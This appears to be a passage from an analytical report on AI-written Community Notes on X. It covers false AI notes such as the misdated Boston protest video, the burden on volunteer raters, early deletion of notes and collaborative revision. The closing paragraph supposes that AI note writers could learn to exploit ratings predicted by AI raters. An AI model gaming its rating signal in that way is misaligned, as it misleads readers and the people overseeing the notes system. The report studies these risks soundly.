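The Community Writer uses both the specially trained CN Grok and the standard Grok 4.20. X's results for June combine the two, so they don't show what the training added. On a random 10% of posts, X allowed the system to submit a note from each model when both notes passed its filters. X could fairly easily compare the ratings of those pairs, separately for raters on each side. This would come much closer to testing the effect of training on community feedback than anything yet published.

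#### False notes

Neither field study had experts check whether the published notes were true. Li and Bakker found that the AI writer cited sources with better reputations for factual reporting than the ones human writers cited. But their automated checks, like the filters used for Supernotes, didn't test whether the linked pages supported the note.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) gives examples of false AI notes. One said that a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that was later deleted. Another note said that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and raters rejected it. The rating system kept both notes from appearing under posts, but the Boston example shows that even an unpublished note can do harm. Nobody has counted how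 many other false notes passed the rating system.

### The load on raters

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could write more notes than volunteers could rate. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be published, and in June 2026, 54% of unresolved notes had fewer. Human writers also contribute to this shortage by proposing notes on posts that hardly anyone sees.

R Street counted all ratings, including those on unpublished notes, and found 304 per published note for AI and 908 for people. AI notes were about twice as likely to be published, and each received fewer ratings, about 55 on average compared with 81. R Street treats both differences as efficiency. But fewer ratings also mean that fewer people check a note for mistakes and that a coordinated group has fewer honest votes to overcome. The totals include ratings that arrived after publication, so they overstate how many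 a note needs to be published.

Unnecessary AI notes waste some of the raters' time. Raters said that the post didn't need a note in 51% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes. R Street estimates that contributors spent about 6,900 hours on these ratings in seven months, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

The Community Writer saves ratings by deleting notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It checks new ratings every minute, including how they divide between left, center and right, and can delete a note after only three or four. In June it produced 52% of published notes while using 22% of all ratings. Early deletion could also make it easier to suppress notes, because a few hostile raters might get one deleted before anyone else sees it. Miller and colleagues report no test of such an attack.

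#### Asking raters for more than a score

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Notes improved less after suggestions from raters far to the left or right.

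X published only 1.8% of collaborative notes. These notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. X treats each revision as a new note, so it starts again without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. An AI lab would face a similar problem if it collected fresh human ratings every time its model changed. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the old ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

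Li and colleagues propose reusing approved notes when the same claim appears in a new post, so that one set of ratings can apply to many posts. Raters would still need a way to reject a bad match. R Street suggests adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings to represent different political views, and giving their votes less weight than people's. More notes would then reach a verdict, but the score would depend partly on predicted ratings, which AI writers could learn to exploit.
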